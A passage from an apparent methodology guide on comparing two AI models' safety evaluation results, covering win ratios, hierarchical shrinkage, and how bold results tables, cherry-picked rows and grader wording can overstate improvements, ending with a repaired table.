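The win ratio needs a ranking of outcomes but no numerical weights. Pocock, Ariti and colleagues (2012), in *The win ratio*, introduced it because the usual composite emphasizes each patient's first event, which is often one of the less important ones. It is growing in popularity, especially in cardiovascular trials, according to Pocock, Gregson and colleagues (2024), in *The win ratio in cardiology trials*. In the matched version, researchers proceed as follows:

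1. Rank the outcomes from most to least important, such as death and then hospital admission.
2. Pair each patient on the new drug with a patient in the control group who had a similar risk at the start.
3. Compare the two on the most important outcome. If one died and the other was still alive at that point, the survivor wins.
4. If this doesn't settle it, compare them on the next outcome, and so on down the list. If no outcome separates them, the pair is a tie.
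5. Divide the new drug's wins by its losses. A ratio above 1 favors the new drug.

In another version, researchers compare every patient on the new drug with every patient in the control group. The outcomes can also be of different types. Gregson et al. (2024) point out in *Use of the Win Ratio for Analysis of Stroke Trials* that a ranking could start with death and then use a numerical scale. An AI evaluator could similarly rank severe outputs first and a harm score from 0 to 10 second.

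Both models can answer the same prompts, so AI evaluators can pair outputs by prompt instead of matching patients by risk. Suppose A's two severe outputs and B's five are all on different prompts. B then wins the first two prompts and loses the other five. On the remaining 993 prompts, suppose that only A gave a mild output on 80, only B did on 40, and both did on 20.

| Decided by | B wins | B loses |
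|---|---|---|
| Severe outputs | 2 | 5 |
| Mild outputs | 80 | 40 |
| Total | 82 | 45 |

The win ratio is 82/45, or about 1.8, with a 95% interval from about 1.3 to 2.6. B wins clearly, even though severe outputs came first in the ranking. The ranking determines which outcome counts on each prompt, but a win on a mild output adds as much to the total as a win on a severe one. If B had given 41 severe outputs instead of 5, and the rest of the table had stayed the same, the win ratio would still have been slightly above 1.

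The win ratio therefore gives little protection against rare catastrophic harm. It works better when the most serious outcome is common enough to decide many pairs, as death may be in a trial of severe heart failure. A report should always show the wins and losses at each level. On severe outputs alone, B wins two prompts and loses five, a ratio of 0.4, although seven prompts are too few to support a firm conclusion.

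The ratio also leaves out ties, which make up 873 of the 1,000 prompts here. It would still be 1.8 if the 82 wins and 45 losses came from a million prompts, even though the two models would almost never differ. The developer should also report the difference between wins and losses as a share of all prompts, which is 3.7% here.

With three or more models, win ratios can also go around in a circle. Suppose three models answer three prompts:

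| Prompt | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Mild | Severe |
| 2 | Mild | Severe | Safe |
| 3 | Severe | Safe | Mild |

X beats Y on two of the three prompts, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two. Each model gave one safe answer, one mildly unsafe answer and one severely unsafe answer, so there is no reason to prefer one over another. A leaderboard based on matched win ratios may not have a consistent order.

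The win ratio is most useful for comparing two models when people agree on which failures are worse but not on how much worse, and when the worst failures are fairly common. An evaluator might use it to compare two customer service models, treating false statements about refunds as worse than rude replies, and rude replies as worse than needless refusals.

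## Estimate all metrics together in one statistical model

A hierarchical model estimates all eight of B's changes together and moves the extreme estimates toward the average, because extreme results are usually partly due to chance. Corrections such as Holm's leave the measured changes as they are and make it harder to call them significant.

The hierarchy in a hierarchical model consists of the individual metrics and, above them, the distribution that their true changes come from. The model doesn't rank the metrics, unlike hierarchical testing, which tests them in order of importance.

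### How shrinkage works

The model assumes that the true changes follow a bell curve with mean M and variance V. Each measured change is the true change plus sampling error, which has variance s². The best estimate of a true change is then:

estimate = M + k × (measured change − M)

k = V / (V + s²)

Each estimate keeps a share k of the result's distance from the mean M. If the tests are precise, or the metrics' true values differ widely, k is close to 1 and the estimates stay close to the results. If chance could explain most of the spread, k is close to 0 and every estimate ends up near M. Statisticians call this adjustment toward the mean "shrinkage" or "partial pooling". The developer doesn't know M and V but can estimate both from the results.

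In *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, Efron (2010) applies the method to 18 baseball players who had each batted 45 times in the 1970 season. Shrinkage toward their overall average of 0.265 cut Roberto Clemente's average from 0.400 to 0.294 and raised Thurman Munson's from 0.178 to 0.247. The shrunken averages predicted the rest of the season with less than a third of the total squared error of the raw averages. James and Stein proved that, for four or more independent results with normally distributed errors of equal variance, shrinkage lowers the expected total squared error whatever the true values are.

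Their theorem applies to the total error, not to the error for any one player. Clemente was an unusually good hitter and hit 0.346 over the rest of the season, so the shrunken estimate was too low by about as much as the raw one was too high. A low total error can hide poor estimates for the unusual cases, which Efron calls the "Clemente problem".

### The eight metrics, pooled

To put the eight metrics on one scale, the developer can express each change in standard errors and count improvements as positive. The mean is 1.02. The variance of the eight results is about 3.4, of which sampling error accounts for 1, so V is about 2.4 and k is 2.4/3.4, or 0.71. For direct harmful compliance:

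1.02 + 0.71 × (2.88 − 1.02) ≈ 2.34

| Metric | Measured change | Pooled estimate | 95% interval after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful compliance | 2.88 | 2.34 | 0.7 to 4.0 |
| Jailbreak success | 2.54 | 2.10 | 0.4 to 3.7 |
| Prompt-injection success | 2.17 | 1.83 | 0.2 to 3.5 |
| Sycophancy | 2.00 | 1.71 | 0.1 to 3.4 |
| Deception | 1.17 | 1.13 | −0.5 to 2.8 |
| Self-harm replies | 0.88 | 0.92 | −0.7 to 2.6 |
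| Severe-harm assistance | −1.13 | −0.50 | −2.1 to 1.1 |
| Over-refusal | −2.33 | −1.35 | −3.0 to 0.3 |

(The intervals treat M and V as known, so they are somewhat too narrow.)

Holm's correction left one significant improvement. In the joint model, four improvements have intervals that exclude zero, the same four as with no correction, but the interval for the rise in over-refusal now includes zero. The model pulls results toward the average change, which for B is an improvement, so it shrinks a worsening more than an improvement of the same size.

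### What pooling does to severe-harm assistance

The estimated rise in severe-harm assistance falls by more than half, from about 3 per 1,000 attempts to 1.3. The probability that B really gives severe help more often than A falls from 87%, using that metric's results alone, to 72%. This reassurance comes entirely from B's results on other metrics, such as sycophancy and prompt injection.

A developer could exploit this. Suppose it adds eight mild metrics, and B improved by 3 standard errors on each. The mean rises to 2.01 and k falls to 0.62. The estimate for severe-harm assistance becomes +0.06, a slight improvement, even though the developer has collected no new data on it.

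Standard-error units understate the problem because they make every metric look equally noisy. They also mix the size of a change with the size of the test, since quadrupling the prompts doubles the number of standard errors for the same change. A more natural scale is the change in log-odds, where the odds are failures divided by non-failures. On that scale, the standard error is about 0.21 for over-refusal and 0.84 for severe-harm assistance, which rests on seven successes in all. If V were 0.09, over-refusal would keep 68% of its distance from the mean, while severe-harm assistance, the rarest harm, would shrink the most and keep only 11%.

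### The case against corrections

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) argue in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* that a good hierarchical model makes corrections unnecessary. Corrections control false positives, which require a true difference of exactly zero, and Gelman, Hill and Yajima rarely believe that a difference is exactly zero. That is reasonable for A and B, since almost any retraining will change every rate a little. They worry more about getting the direction of a difference wrong (a Type S error) or its size wrong (a Type M error).

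They also object that a correction widens the interval around each estimate without using the other results to estimate how large the true differences tend to be. A hierarchical model does use them. When the true differences seem small, it shrinks the gaps between estimates faster than it narrows the intervals, so fewer comparisons are significant.

They tested this with simulations based on a study of coaching for the SAT, a college admissions test, at eight schools. The estimates had standard errors of 9 to 18 points, while the schools' true effects had a standard deviation of only 5. They compared all 28 pairs of schools in each of 1,000 simulations.

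| Result | Separate estimates, no correction | Hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one significant difference | 47% | 5% |
| Comparisons that were significant | 7% | 0.5% |
| Significant comparisons with the right sign | 63% | 89% |

The model also adapts when the true differences are large. For average mathematics scores in US states, it allowed more confident claims than a correction for the false discovery rate did.

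This is strong evidence for comparisons between schools. But a safety report is meant to show whether each metric differs from zero, and shrinkage toward a common mean protects against false claims of a difference only if that mean is near zero. Gelman and colleagues also analyzed a program for premature babies at eight sites. After they divided the babies by birth weight, none of the model's intervals came close to including zero, while four of the Bonferroni intervals included it. The model's extra confidence is reasonable if the program has much the same effect everywhere. The common mean adds confidence in B's four surviving improvements in the same way, but it is much less clear that the added confidence is justified there.

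### Are the metrics exchangeable?

The model assumes that the metrics are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the results the developer has no reason to expect more improvement on one than on another. Eight sites running the same program come close to meeting this assumption, but the eight safety metrics don't. A developer that trained B to refuse more would expect harmful compliance to fall and over-refusal to rise, and would have no good reason to infer anything about biological weapons from progress on flattery.

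Gelman and colleagues write that extending the model to different outcomes often takes "a bigger methodological and conceptual jump". The extension is fairly natural for several measures of the same thing and harder for measures from unrelated areas. In their example, the outcomes were eight cognitive tests. They put the scores on a common scale and let the expected effect depend on the child's age at the test and on whether the test was verbal. This made it more plausible to treat the remaining differences as exchangeable.

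Cancer researchers have the same problem in basket trials, which test one drug on several groups of patients who usually share a genetic marker. Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023) note in *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* that borrowing information between groups can raise statistical power but may also bias estimates and lead to more errors.

### Eight metrics say little about the spread

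Even if the metrics were exchangeable, eight results would give only a rough estimate of V. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 13, so k could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.93. If k is 0.93, the estimate for severe-harm assistance is −0.98, close to the measured value. If k is 0.33, the estimate is +0.31, an improvement. The developer can't determine from the data which estimate is more accurate.

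A fully Bayesian analysis averages over the values of V that remain plausible after seeing the data, rather than picking one. It starts from a prior distribution, which states how plausible each value is before the data. With so few metrics, the choice of prior can matter a lot. *On the half-Cauchy prior for a global scale parameter* (2011) recommends a prior with a long tail, which leaves room for large differences, and warns that the commonly used inverse-gamma prior can badly distort the results when only a few effects are real. *From mechanism to phenotype*, a paper on basket trials, points out that Bayesian models in general don't solve the problem of small samples. With sparse data they rely on the prior, which makes estimates more stable but not necessarily more precise.

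### False positives in a mixed set of results

*Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting* (Lee, 2024) offers some evidence that a hierarchical model can control the family-wise error rate. Lee simulated trials with one to ten endpoints and claimed success on an endpoint if the model gave at least a 98.5% probability of a benefit. The family-wise error rate stayed below 2.5% and fell as the number of endpoints grew, even though the threshold never changed. The model also had more power than the Bonferroni, Holm or Hochberg methods.

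But Lee measured the error rate only in simulations where the drug had no effect on any endpoint. That case suits the model because every true effect equals the common mean. The model does worse when only some effects are real. Suppose B's true improvement is 3 standard errors on each of seven metrics and zero on the eighth. Holm would wrongly declare an improvement on the eighth at most 2.5% of the time, but the simple model used for the table above would put that metric's whole interval above zero nearly half the time.

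This objection holds even if no true effect is exactly zero. If the eighth metric had worsened by 0.3 standard errors, an analyst using the model would still declare an improvement about a third of the time, which is a Type S error.

According to Lee, regulators can accept a Bayesian adjustment if the plan fixes the model and thresholds in advance and simulations show acceptable error rates. An AI developer's simulations should include cases where only some metrics improve, especially the case where every metric improves except the one for the gravest harm.

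### Separate groups and correlated changes

The simplest fix is to exclude severe-harm assistance from the pool. Its estimate then stays at −1.13, with its own wide interval, and the estimate for direct harmful compliance changes only slightly, from 2.34 to 2.38.

It could also pool only metrics that plausibly change together. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) does this for task performance, sharing information between related subdomains but treating broader domains as independent. For B, the obvious group is direct harmful compliance, jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their measured changes, 2.88, 2.54 and 2.17, differ by less than chance alone would usually produce. The estimate of V is therefore zero, and the formula gives all three metrics the same value, 2.53. This is consistent with the suspicion that the three metrics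 reflect one change, though three metrics are far too few to establish it.

Grouping can greatly change the findings. Efron (2008), in *Simultaneous inference*, reanalyzed brain scans that compared six dyslexic children with six others at 15,443 locations. A single analysis, controlling the false discovery rate at 10%, found 198 significant locations, nine of them in the back half of the brain. Separate analyses of the two halves found 281 in the front and none in the back. But the dividing line was arbitrary, and when Efron analyzed a narrower band containing many of the significant locations, using a baseline estimated from that band, none remained significant. A developer should therefore write down its groups, and its reasons for choosing them, before the evaluation.

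When metrics are related but not alike, the model can give each group its own mean and variance and let the true changes correlate, as Gelman and colleagues did for lighter and heavier babies. Suppose that before the evaluation the developer expected no change on average in direct harmful compliance or over-refusal, with a variance of 2.4 for each and a correlation of −0.7 between improvements on the two. The estimate for over-refusal is then −1.98, with an interval from −3.5 to −0.4. It again shows the worsening that disappeared in the common pool, because a large gain in refusing harmful requests now counts as evidence that B also refuses more harmless ones.

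The developer can't estimate the correlation between two metrics from those two metrics alone. The −0.7 is in line with what Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found across models, but the developer's own past updates would be a better guide. If the developer scores several metrics on the same transcripts, it also has to account for correlated sampling errors. *Systematically exploring repurposing effects of antihypertensives*, which pools results for 262 health outcomes, does this by including both the sizes of the errors and their estimated covariances in the statistical model.

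### NIST's mixed models

AI evaluators have begun to use statistical models of this kind, mostly to measure capability. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. The report separates two quantities that a single score can stand for. Benchmark accuracy is how well an AI model does on the fixed questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all questions of that kind.

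The distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy affects the uncertainty more than the score. In Miller's example of repeated answers, the choice of prompts accounts for a third of the variance when the model answers each prompt once. An interval for generalized accuracy should include that third, but one for benchmark accuracy should not. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on the wider set of questions. For severe-harm assistance, the wider set is the relevant one because real attackers won't use the developer's 1,000 prompts.

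Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks and estimated generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models. A simple version resembles item response theory but also assumes that the questions' difficulties follow a bell curve. The scores were similar to plain averages, but the intervals were often narrower. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, this precision depends on extra assumptions, some of which evaluators can check.

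The mixed models also show where the variation comes from. On two sets of reasoning tasks, a group of AI models averaged about 83%. On questions about simple tables, the AI models were fairly consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly, but did better on some questions than on others. On questions about logical validity, more of the variation came from repeated answers to the same question. For a safety metric, the first pattern would suggest that the model reliably fails on particular prompts, and the second that it fails unpredictably.

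### HiBayES

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting hierarchical Bayesian models to evaluation results. The paper states that the framework needs no adjustment for multiple comparisons because one model estimates everything at once. Its three examples show how to use the method but don't measure how often the method leads to false claims.

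In the first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The statistical model estimated its accuracy at 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, and its overall performance halfway between. A plain average over all questions would be about 78%, because there were more reasoning questions. Under the prior, the two log-odds were likely to differ by only about 0.1, but they differed by about 1.8. The prior had little effect on the estimates because there were thousands of answers, but with 20 questions in each area it would have pulled them close together.

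The second example compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. Ordinary t-tests and the hierarchical model showed GPT-4o doing better on the same two, so with this much data the hierarchical model added little to the conclusions. In the third example, four AI models attempted the 165 tasks of GAIA, a test of AI assistants, about ten times each per setting. They usually passed a task every time or failed it every time. A statistical model that gave each task its own chance of success fitted the results much better than one that didn't.

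The framework's equivalence rule would be risky in a safety report because a smaller test makes it easier to call two models equivalent. Luettgau and colleagues call two models equivalent if one model's 95% interval lies entirely inside the other's. Suppose model A gives severe help in 2 of 1,000 attempts, and the developer tests model B only 100 times and sees no failures. With a flat prior, B's interval runs from 0 to 2.9% and contains A's, so the models count as equivalent even though B's rate could be more than ten times A's. B would fail a non-inferiority test because 100 attempts provide too little evidence.

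Neither project estimates several different safety outcomes together. The HiBayES examples measure only correct answers or completed tasks, and the three benchmarks in AI 800-3 also test capability. Luettgau and colleagues leave better estimates of the correlations between tasks to future work. The software could fit a joint model of harmful compliance, over-refusal and deception, but B's developer would have to choose the groups, correlations and priors, and show by simulation that the result doesn't hide a rise in severe harm.

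## Lay out the results table

Developers usually present results like B's in a table with one row per metric and the better number in bold. The table below does this for models A and B, with 1,000 prompts per metric and rates that match the p-values used so far. Lower rates are better.

| Metric | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful compliance | 6.0% | **3.3%** |
| Jailbreak success | 14.0% | **10.3%** |
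| Prompt-injection success | 9.1% | **6.5%** |
| Over-refusal | **4.0%** | 6.3% |
| Sycophancy | 20.5% | **17.0%** |
| Deception | 11.0% | **9.4%** |
| Self-harm replies | 2.7% | **2.1%** |
| Severe-harm assistance | **0.2%** | 0.5% |

B has six bold cells and A has two. Holm's procedure supports only one of B's six, direct harmful compliance. The developer's own plan rules out even that claim because B failed a guardrail. Many tables also end with an average, which would give B a seventh bold cell (6.9% against 8.4%).

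### What a bold cell means

Bold type marks the lower number in each row, however small the difference. Sycophancy fell by 35 answers per 1,000 and self-harm replies by 6, but each looks like one win for B. If the developer ran the same model twice and labeled the runs A and B, every row would still have a bold number, except where the two runs tied exactly.

Readers then tend to count the wins. Even if B is no safer than A, it would win six or more of the eight rows 14.5% of the time with independent errors, and about 36% of the time if the errors correlate at 0.6. A is equally likely to win that many, so with correlated errors about 72% of such tables would seem to have a clear winner. Even winning all eight rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because B would do so 0.4% of the time with independent errors but about 15% of the time with a correlation of 0.6.

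Practical Cheminformatics' *Comparing Classification Models* (2023), a blog post about machine learning in drug discovery, calls this format "the dreaded bold table". In its example, one of three methods for predicting a drug side effect scores highest on two of three metrics. Statistical tests found significant differences on only one metric, where that method and the runner-up both beat the third method but did not differ significantly from each other.

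Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined what a higher average score implies about AI models. Oh took ten public leaderboards, mostly compared the top 20 models on each, and applied three checks to every pair:

- The average difference is more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the differences across tasks.
- The model with the better average wins on more than 60% of tasks.
- Reversing the order of the two models would require removing more than 20% of the tasks.

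Overall, more than half of the comparisons failed at least one check. The failure rate ranged from 39% on a leaderboard of language models' general knowledge to 75% on one for forecasting, and was 44% on the other language-model leaderboard. On the general-knowledge leaderboard, the top model led the second by 0.0007 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using more tasks didn't lower the failure rate there, which was about the same with 7 subjects as with 57.

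Oh doesn't treat the checks as requirements, and a ranking that fails one may still be right. Passing all three isn't enough to support a safety claim. In the table above, B passes easily: its average improvement is about 0.7 standard deviations, it wins 75% of the rows, and reversing the average would require removing four of the eight metrics. Yet B may give severe help more often than A. The checks test whether a lead is broad and stable, and they give biological weapons the same weight as flattery. Oh notes that benchmarks that report several metrics at once may behave differently.

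### How selection adds wins

The table of A and B at least includes every metric and marks A's wins. A developer could make B look better by bolding only B's wins. The two metrics that got worse would then be in ordinary type, and a reader skimming the table could easily miss them.

The developer could also drop those two rows and show six wins out of six. Even if A and B are equally safe on eight independent metrics, B will win at least four of them 64% of the time, so a developer that reports only four metrics can usually show B winning all four.

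Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *The UCR Time Series Archive* with a deliberately bad method. The archive is a collection of data sets for testing methods that classify time series, such as heartbeats. Their "new" method was the standard baseline with the first quarter of every series thrown away. They wrote a mock results section, using only real numbers, in which it beats the baseline on all 20 data sets shown. Across the full 85 data sets, the method lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point on only 19, all of which appear in the mock table. On one of the omitted data sets, the error rate rises by 23 points.

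Sound methods can benefit from the same trick. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) ranked 13 forecasting methods on every possible subset of a group of standard data sets, and looked for the subset on which each method ranked highest.

| Data sets reported | Methods that could rank first | Methods that could rank in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
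| 4 | 46% | 77% |
| 6 | Not stated | 77% |

Papers in this field typically use three to six data sets. These percentages show what a determined author could do, but they don't measure actual practice. Roque and colleagues also call random selections "cherry-picking", because a small random sample can be unrepresentative too.

Leaving something out can be reasonable if the researchers explain why. For one of their agent benchmarks, Li and colleagues used only the stronger attack setting, because most models had scored close to zero in the basic one and could not be ranked by those results. That makes sense for a ranking, but in a safety report, a row where both models score close to zero is still worth showing, since a reader may want to know that neither model fails there.

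### Choosing the old model

The results in a table also depend on which older model B is compared with. Suppose B is exactly as safe as three earlier models on some metric. If the developer chooses one of them in advance, B has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant improvement over it. If the developer instead chooses whichever of the three happened to score worst, the chance rises to about 6%.

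The best baseline for B is usually the model users have now. A comparison with a much older model may show a real improvement, but it doesn't show what will change for current users. *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of what AI companies disclose after release, found that six of nine providers publish safety comparisons between versions. Google, for example, compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro.

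The table should also give each model's exact version identifier. *Silent Updates* points out that on Google's cloud service, an automatically updated model name always refers to the latest stable version. Two tests under the same name may therefore be tests of different models.

Taking A's scores from an earlier report is risky because the grading may have changed. Xinran Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had one language model grade the same answers under 12 differently worded sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The grader judged 12.1% of Kimi K2.5's answers harmful under one wording and 3.9% under another, though both set out the same procedure and gave the grader the same kind of expert role. A developer that changed its grading instructions between reports could announce a fall of about eight percentage points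 without changing the model.

The developer should therefore run A again, with the same prompts and grader as B. This can still introduce bias, because whoever runs both models can take more care over the settings for one of them. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lists re-scoring competitors as a pitfall of model comparisons. Publishing the settings for both models lets others check them.

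### Splitting and merging rows

A developer can add wins by splitting a favorable metric into several. Suppose it divides the 1,000 prompts for direct harmful compliance into fraud, violence, stalking and drugs, with 250 prompts each. If B's true improvement equals the observed one and is the same for every subject, B has about a 92% chance of scoring better on any given subject. The developer can then expect three or four bold cells instead of one, from the same answers. Each of the four differences has only about a 30% chance of being statistically significant, because each test uses a quarter of the prompts.

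Merging rows can hide a result that got worse. If the developer pools direct harmful compliance with severe-harm assistance under "harmful requests", A fails on 62 of 2,000 prompts and B on 38. B gets one bold cell, and the table no longer shows that severe-harm assistance rose from 2 to 5.

*Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes two similar practices in bias testing. In one, developers test a system for discrimination by race, sex, age and other attributes, then report only the favorable results. In the other, they try several definitions of fairness and report the one that suits them. This is possible because a system may look fair by one common definition and unfair by another.

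Splitting a metric can also be good practice. In Zhang's study, changing the grader's wording moved the rate of harmful answers by up to 40 percentage points for copyright requests, but by no more than 5.4 points in any other category. Copyright made up a quarter of the requests, so it accounts for much of the uncertainty in the overall rate, and a separate row for it would help readers. The developer should choose the categories before seeing the results and use the same rule to split both models' good and bad metrics.

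### How few choices it takes

These choices can be combined. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, reanalyzed a published comparison of 13 methods for predicting how long cancer patients survive. They varied four decisions:

- which of the 18 data sets to include (nine options)
- which of two performance measures to use
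- how to fill in results when a method failed to run (four options)
- how to combine results across data sets (four options)

This gave 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 possible rankings. Eight of the 13 methods ranked first in at least one of them, and another four got as high as second. The remaining method, which uses no information about the individual patient, got as high as third. Ten of the 13 methods came last or tied for last in at least one ranking.

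Researchers are unlikely to try all 288 combinations, so Nießl and colleagues simulated one who favors a particular method and makes the four decisions in turn, each time keeping the option that helps that method most. Eight of the 13 methods reached their best possible rank this way, and 11 needed no more than two changes from the original analysis, each of which could look reasonable on its own.

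The choice of performance measure and data sets affected the rankings most. An AI developer makes similar choices when it decides which safety metrics to include and what counts as a failure. Still, the rankings weren't arbitrary, since one simple method that used only clinical information, such as age, came first or second in about half of the combinations.

### How often published tables overstate results

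*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 347 papers from a leading 2023 conference, 126 on classifying medical images and 221 on outlining structures in them, such as organs or tumors (segmentation). More than 80% of the papers put the best method's results in bold and claimed that a new method outperformed others, but few had tested whether the difference was significant.

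| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that ran a significance test | 13% | 10% |
| Typical lead of the best method, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Typical number of test images | 500 | 62 |
| Papers with more than a 5% chance of a false claim | 86% | 53% |
| Papers with more than a 30% chance of a false claim | 58% | 25% |

In classification, a lead of 0.01 on 500 images amounts to five images. The researchers calculate that a classification paper would need at least 4,000 images to support a claim based on a lead that small, and a segmentation paper would need about 620.

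The study estimated the chance of a false claim from each paper's reported lead, its test size, and how often two methods succeed on the same images. Papers rarely report the last of these, so the study estimated it from other data sets. Its conclusions held with higher and lower estimates.

The 86% is the share of papers whose lead was too small to make a false claim unlikely, not the share of claims that are false. Under the study's analysis, the chance of a false claim can't exceed 50%, because the method that scores higher is still more likely than not to be better.

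Unreported rows are common in computer security. For *Benchmarking Crimes*, van der Kouwe, Andriesse and colleagues (2018) had two readers check 50 papers on defenses against attacks, mainly for how the papers measured the slowdown each defense causes. Among the papers where the question applied, 69% used part of a benchmark suite without justifying the selection or describing it clearly. The readers found that 80% of the papers did not adequately show whether differences exceeded random variation. Sixteen of the 50 did not measure slowdowns that their defense could be expected to cause, and 12 used an unsuitable baseline. Van der Kouwe and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate cheating and attributed most of the problems to lack of attention.

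### Evidence from safety metrics

These studies of published tables and rankings cover medical images, software slowdowns, survival prediction, time series and general AI performance. None covers AI safety metrics, so safety tables may be better or worse than the ones studied.

Zhang's study tests how a safety metric is graded, not how published tables are laid out. Six models responded to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, the refusal benchmark discussed earlier. DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on how Zhang worded the grader's instructions. Under every wording, DeepSeek V3 ranked last and MiniMax M2 ranked first or tied for first.

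The middle of the ranking was less stable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a lower rate than GLM-5 under nine wordings, a higher rate under two, and the same rate under one. A developer could therefore get either model's number into bold by choosing the wording of the instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the grader and might have favored its own answers. Zhang did not compare the grades with human judgments, so the study doesn't show which wording is most accurate.

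The rankings that Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared also shifted mainly in the middle, and the three models whose ranks varied most had all been fine-tuned for finance or medicine. A bold cell is therefore least reliable when two models have close scores, as a model and its successor often do.

The best evidence on missing rows comes from *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), which compared what developers and outsiders report. It found that developers' reporting on bias had declined over time. Meta, for example, reported evaluations of bias and harm in detail for OPT, its first LLaMA model and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release at the time of the study. A company may drop an evaluation because it is outdated or expensive, so this doesn't show that Meta hid bad results, but readers can't tell why the reporting changed unless the company gives a reason.

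### Does bold type only help the eye?

A developer might reply that bold type makes a long table easier to read without changing any numbers, and that readers can still see that 2.7% and 2.1% are close. Oh considers a similar defense of average scores, that people choosing a model just want to know which does best on average. Oh accepts that averages help people find good models but does not accept that they justify a claim of superiority.

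Bold type in the table of A and B draws attention to which of the two numbers in each row is lower, the least informative fact about the row. Readers can't check whether a bold cell means anything, because the table doesn't give the number of prompts. The difference between 2.7% and 2.1% could be chance with 1,000 prompts per model but would be overwhelming evidence of a real difference with 100,000. None of the studies above measured how bold type affects readers' judgment, but it does help people find things in a table of forty rows, so the developer can keep it for results that readers should not miss.

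### What each row needs

The most useful number is the change from A to B, with a confidence interval. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends giving the absolute difference first, then the relative difference if it helps, then the interval for the difference and the conditions under which the result holds. Statistical tests come after these. For harmful compliance, the absolute difference is 2.7 percentage points and the relative difference is 45%. For severe-harm assistance, the same change sounds negligible as "0.3 points" but alarming as "two and a half times as often". Giving the counts, 2 and 5 in 1,000, lets readers work out both.

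Separate intervals for A and B are a poor substitute for an interval on the change. The interval for A's over-refusal rate runs from 2.8% to 5.2%, and B's from 4.8% to 7.8%. Because these overlap, a reader might conclude that there is no clear difference. But the interval for the change runs from 0.4 to 4.2 percentage points, which excludes zero. If both models answered the same prompts, this interval should be calculated from the paired differences. Good comparisons seem to be rare. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, reports that only one of five papers he reviewed for a recent leading conference compared models satisfactorily.

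Some safety papers already provide part of this. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which tests defenses for chatbots against attacks that unfold over several messages, repeats its main table with a 95% interval in every cell. It gives the number of dialogues in each test, from 500 to 1,400, and notes that one cell rests on only 300. It also advises looking at the intervals before the scores. But the intervals are for individual scores, so readers still have to work out the differences between scores themselves.

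*Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) suggests that studies with many outcomes use a table showing each effect's size, confidence interval and p-value, with a mark for results that pass a threshold corrected for multiple testing. A safety table also needs to show each metric's role, because the same change has different consequences for a guardrail metric than for an exploratory one.

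The last column can then give the result in words, under rules that the developer sets before the evaluation.

| Result | When to use it | Bold? |
|---|---|---|
| Improved | The plan allows a claim of improvement | Yes |
| Worse | The whole 95% interval shows a worsening | Yes |
| Fails guardrail | The interval reaches the non-inferiority margin | Yes |
| Lower, no claim | The whole interval shows an improvement, but the plan allows no claim | No |
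| Tie | The interval includes zero and lies within limits, set in advance, that are too small to matter | No |
| Unclear | The interval includes zero and extends beyond those limits, or nobody set any | No |

"Tie" and "unclear" are separate labels because a small test can miss a large difference. On deception, the interval runs from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 1.1. If the developer had decided beforehand that a difference of up to 5 points either way would not matter, A and B would tie. The developer set no such limits, so the result is unclear.

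The table shows worsened results in bold without correcting for the number of metrics, so it should have a note underneath that some of the bolded results may be false alarms.

### The repaired table

The developer can now present the same results with the primary metric and guardrails first. The margins are 0.5 percentage points for severe-harm assistance and 5 for over-refusal.

| Metric and role | A | B | Change in percentage points (95% interval) | Result |
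|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful compliance (primary) | 60 of 1,000 | 33 of 1,000 | −2.7 (−4.5 to −0.9) | Lower, no claim |
| Severe-harm assistance (guardrail) | 2 of 1,000 | 5 of 1,000 | +0.3 (−0.3 to +1.0) | **Fails guardrail** |
| Over-refusal (guardrail) | 40 of 1,000 | 63 of 1,000 | +2.3 (+0.4 to +4.2) | **Worse**, within margin |
| Jailbreak success (secondary) | 140 of 1,000 | 103 of 1,000 | −3.7 (−6.6 to −0.8) | Lower, no claim |
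| Prompt-injection success (secondary) | 91 of 1,000 | 65 of 1,000 | −2.6 (−4.9 to −0.3) | Lower, no claim |
| Sycophancy (exploratory) | 205 of 1,000 | 170 of 1,000 | −3.5 (−6.9 to −0.1) | Lower, no claim |
| Deception (exploratory) | 110 of 1,000 | 94 of 1,000 | −1.6 (−4.3 to +1.1) | Unclear |
| Self-harm replies (exploratory) | 27 of 1,000 | 21 of 1,000 | −0.6 (−1.9 to +0.7) | Unclear |

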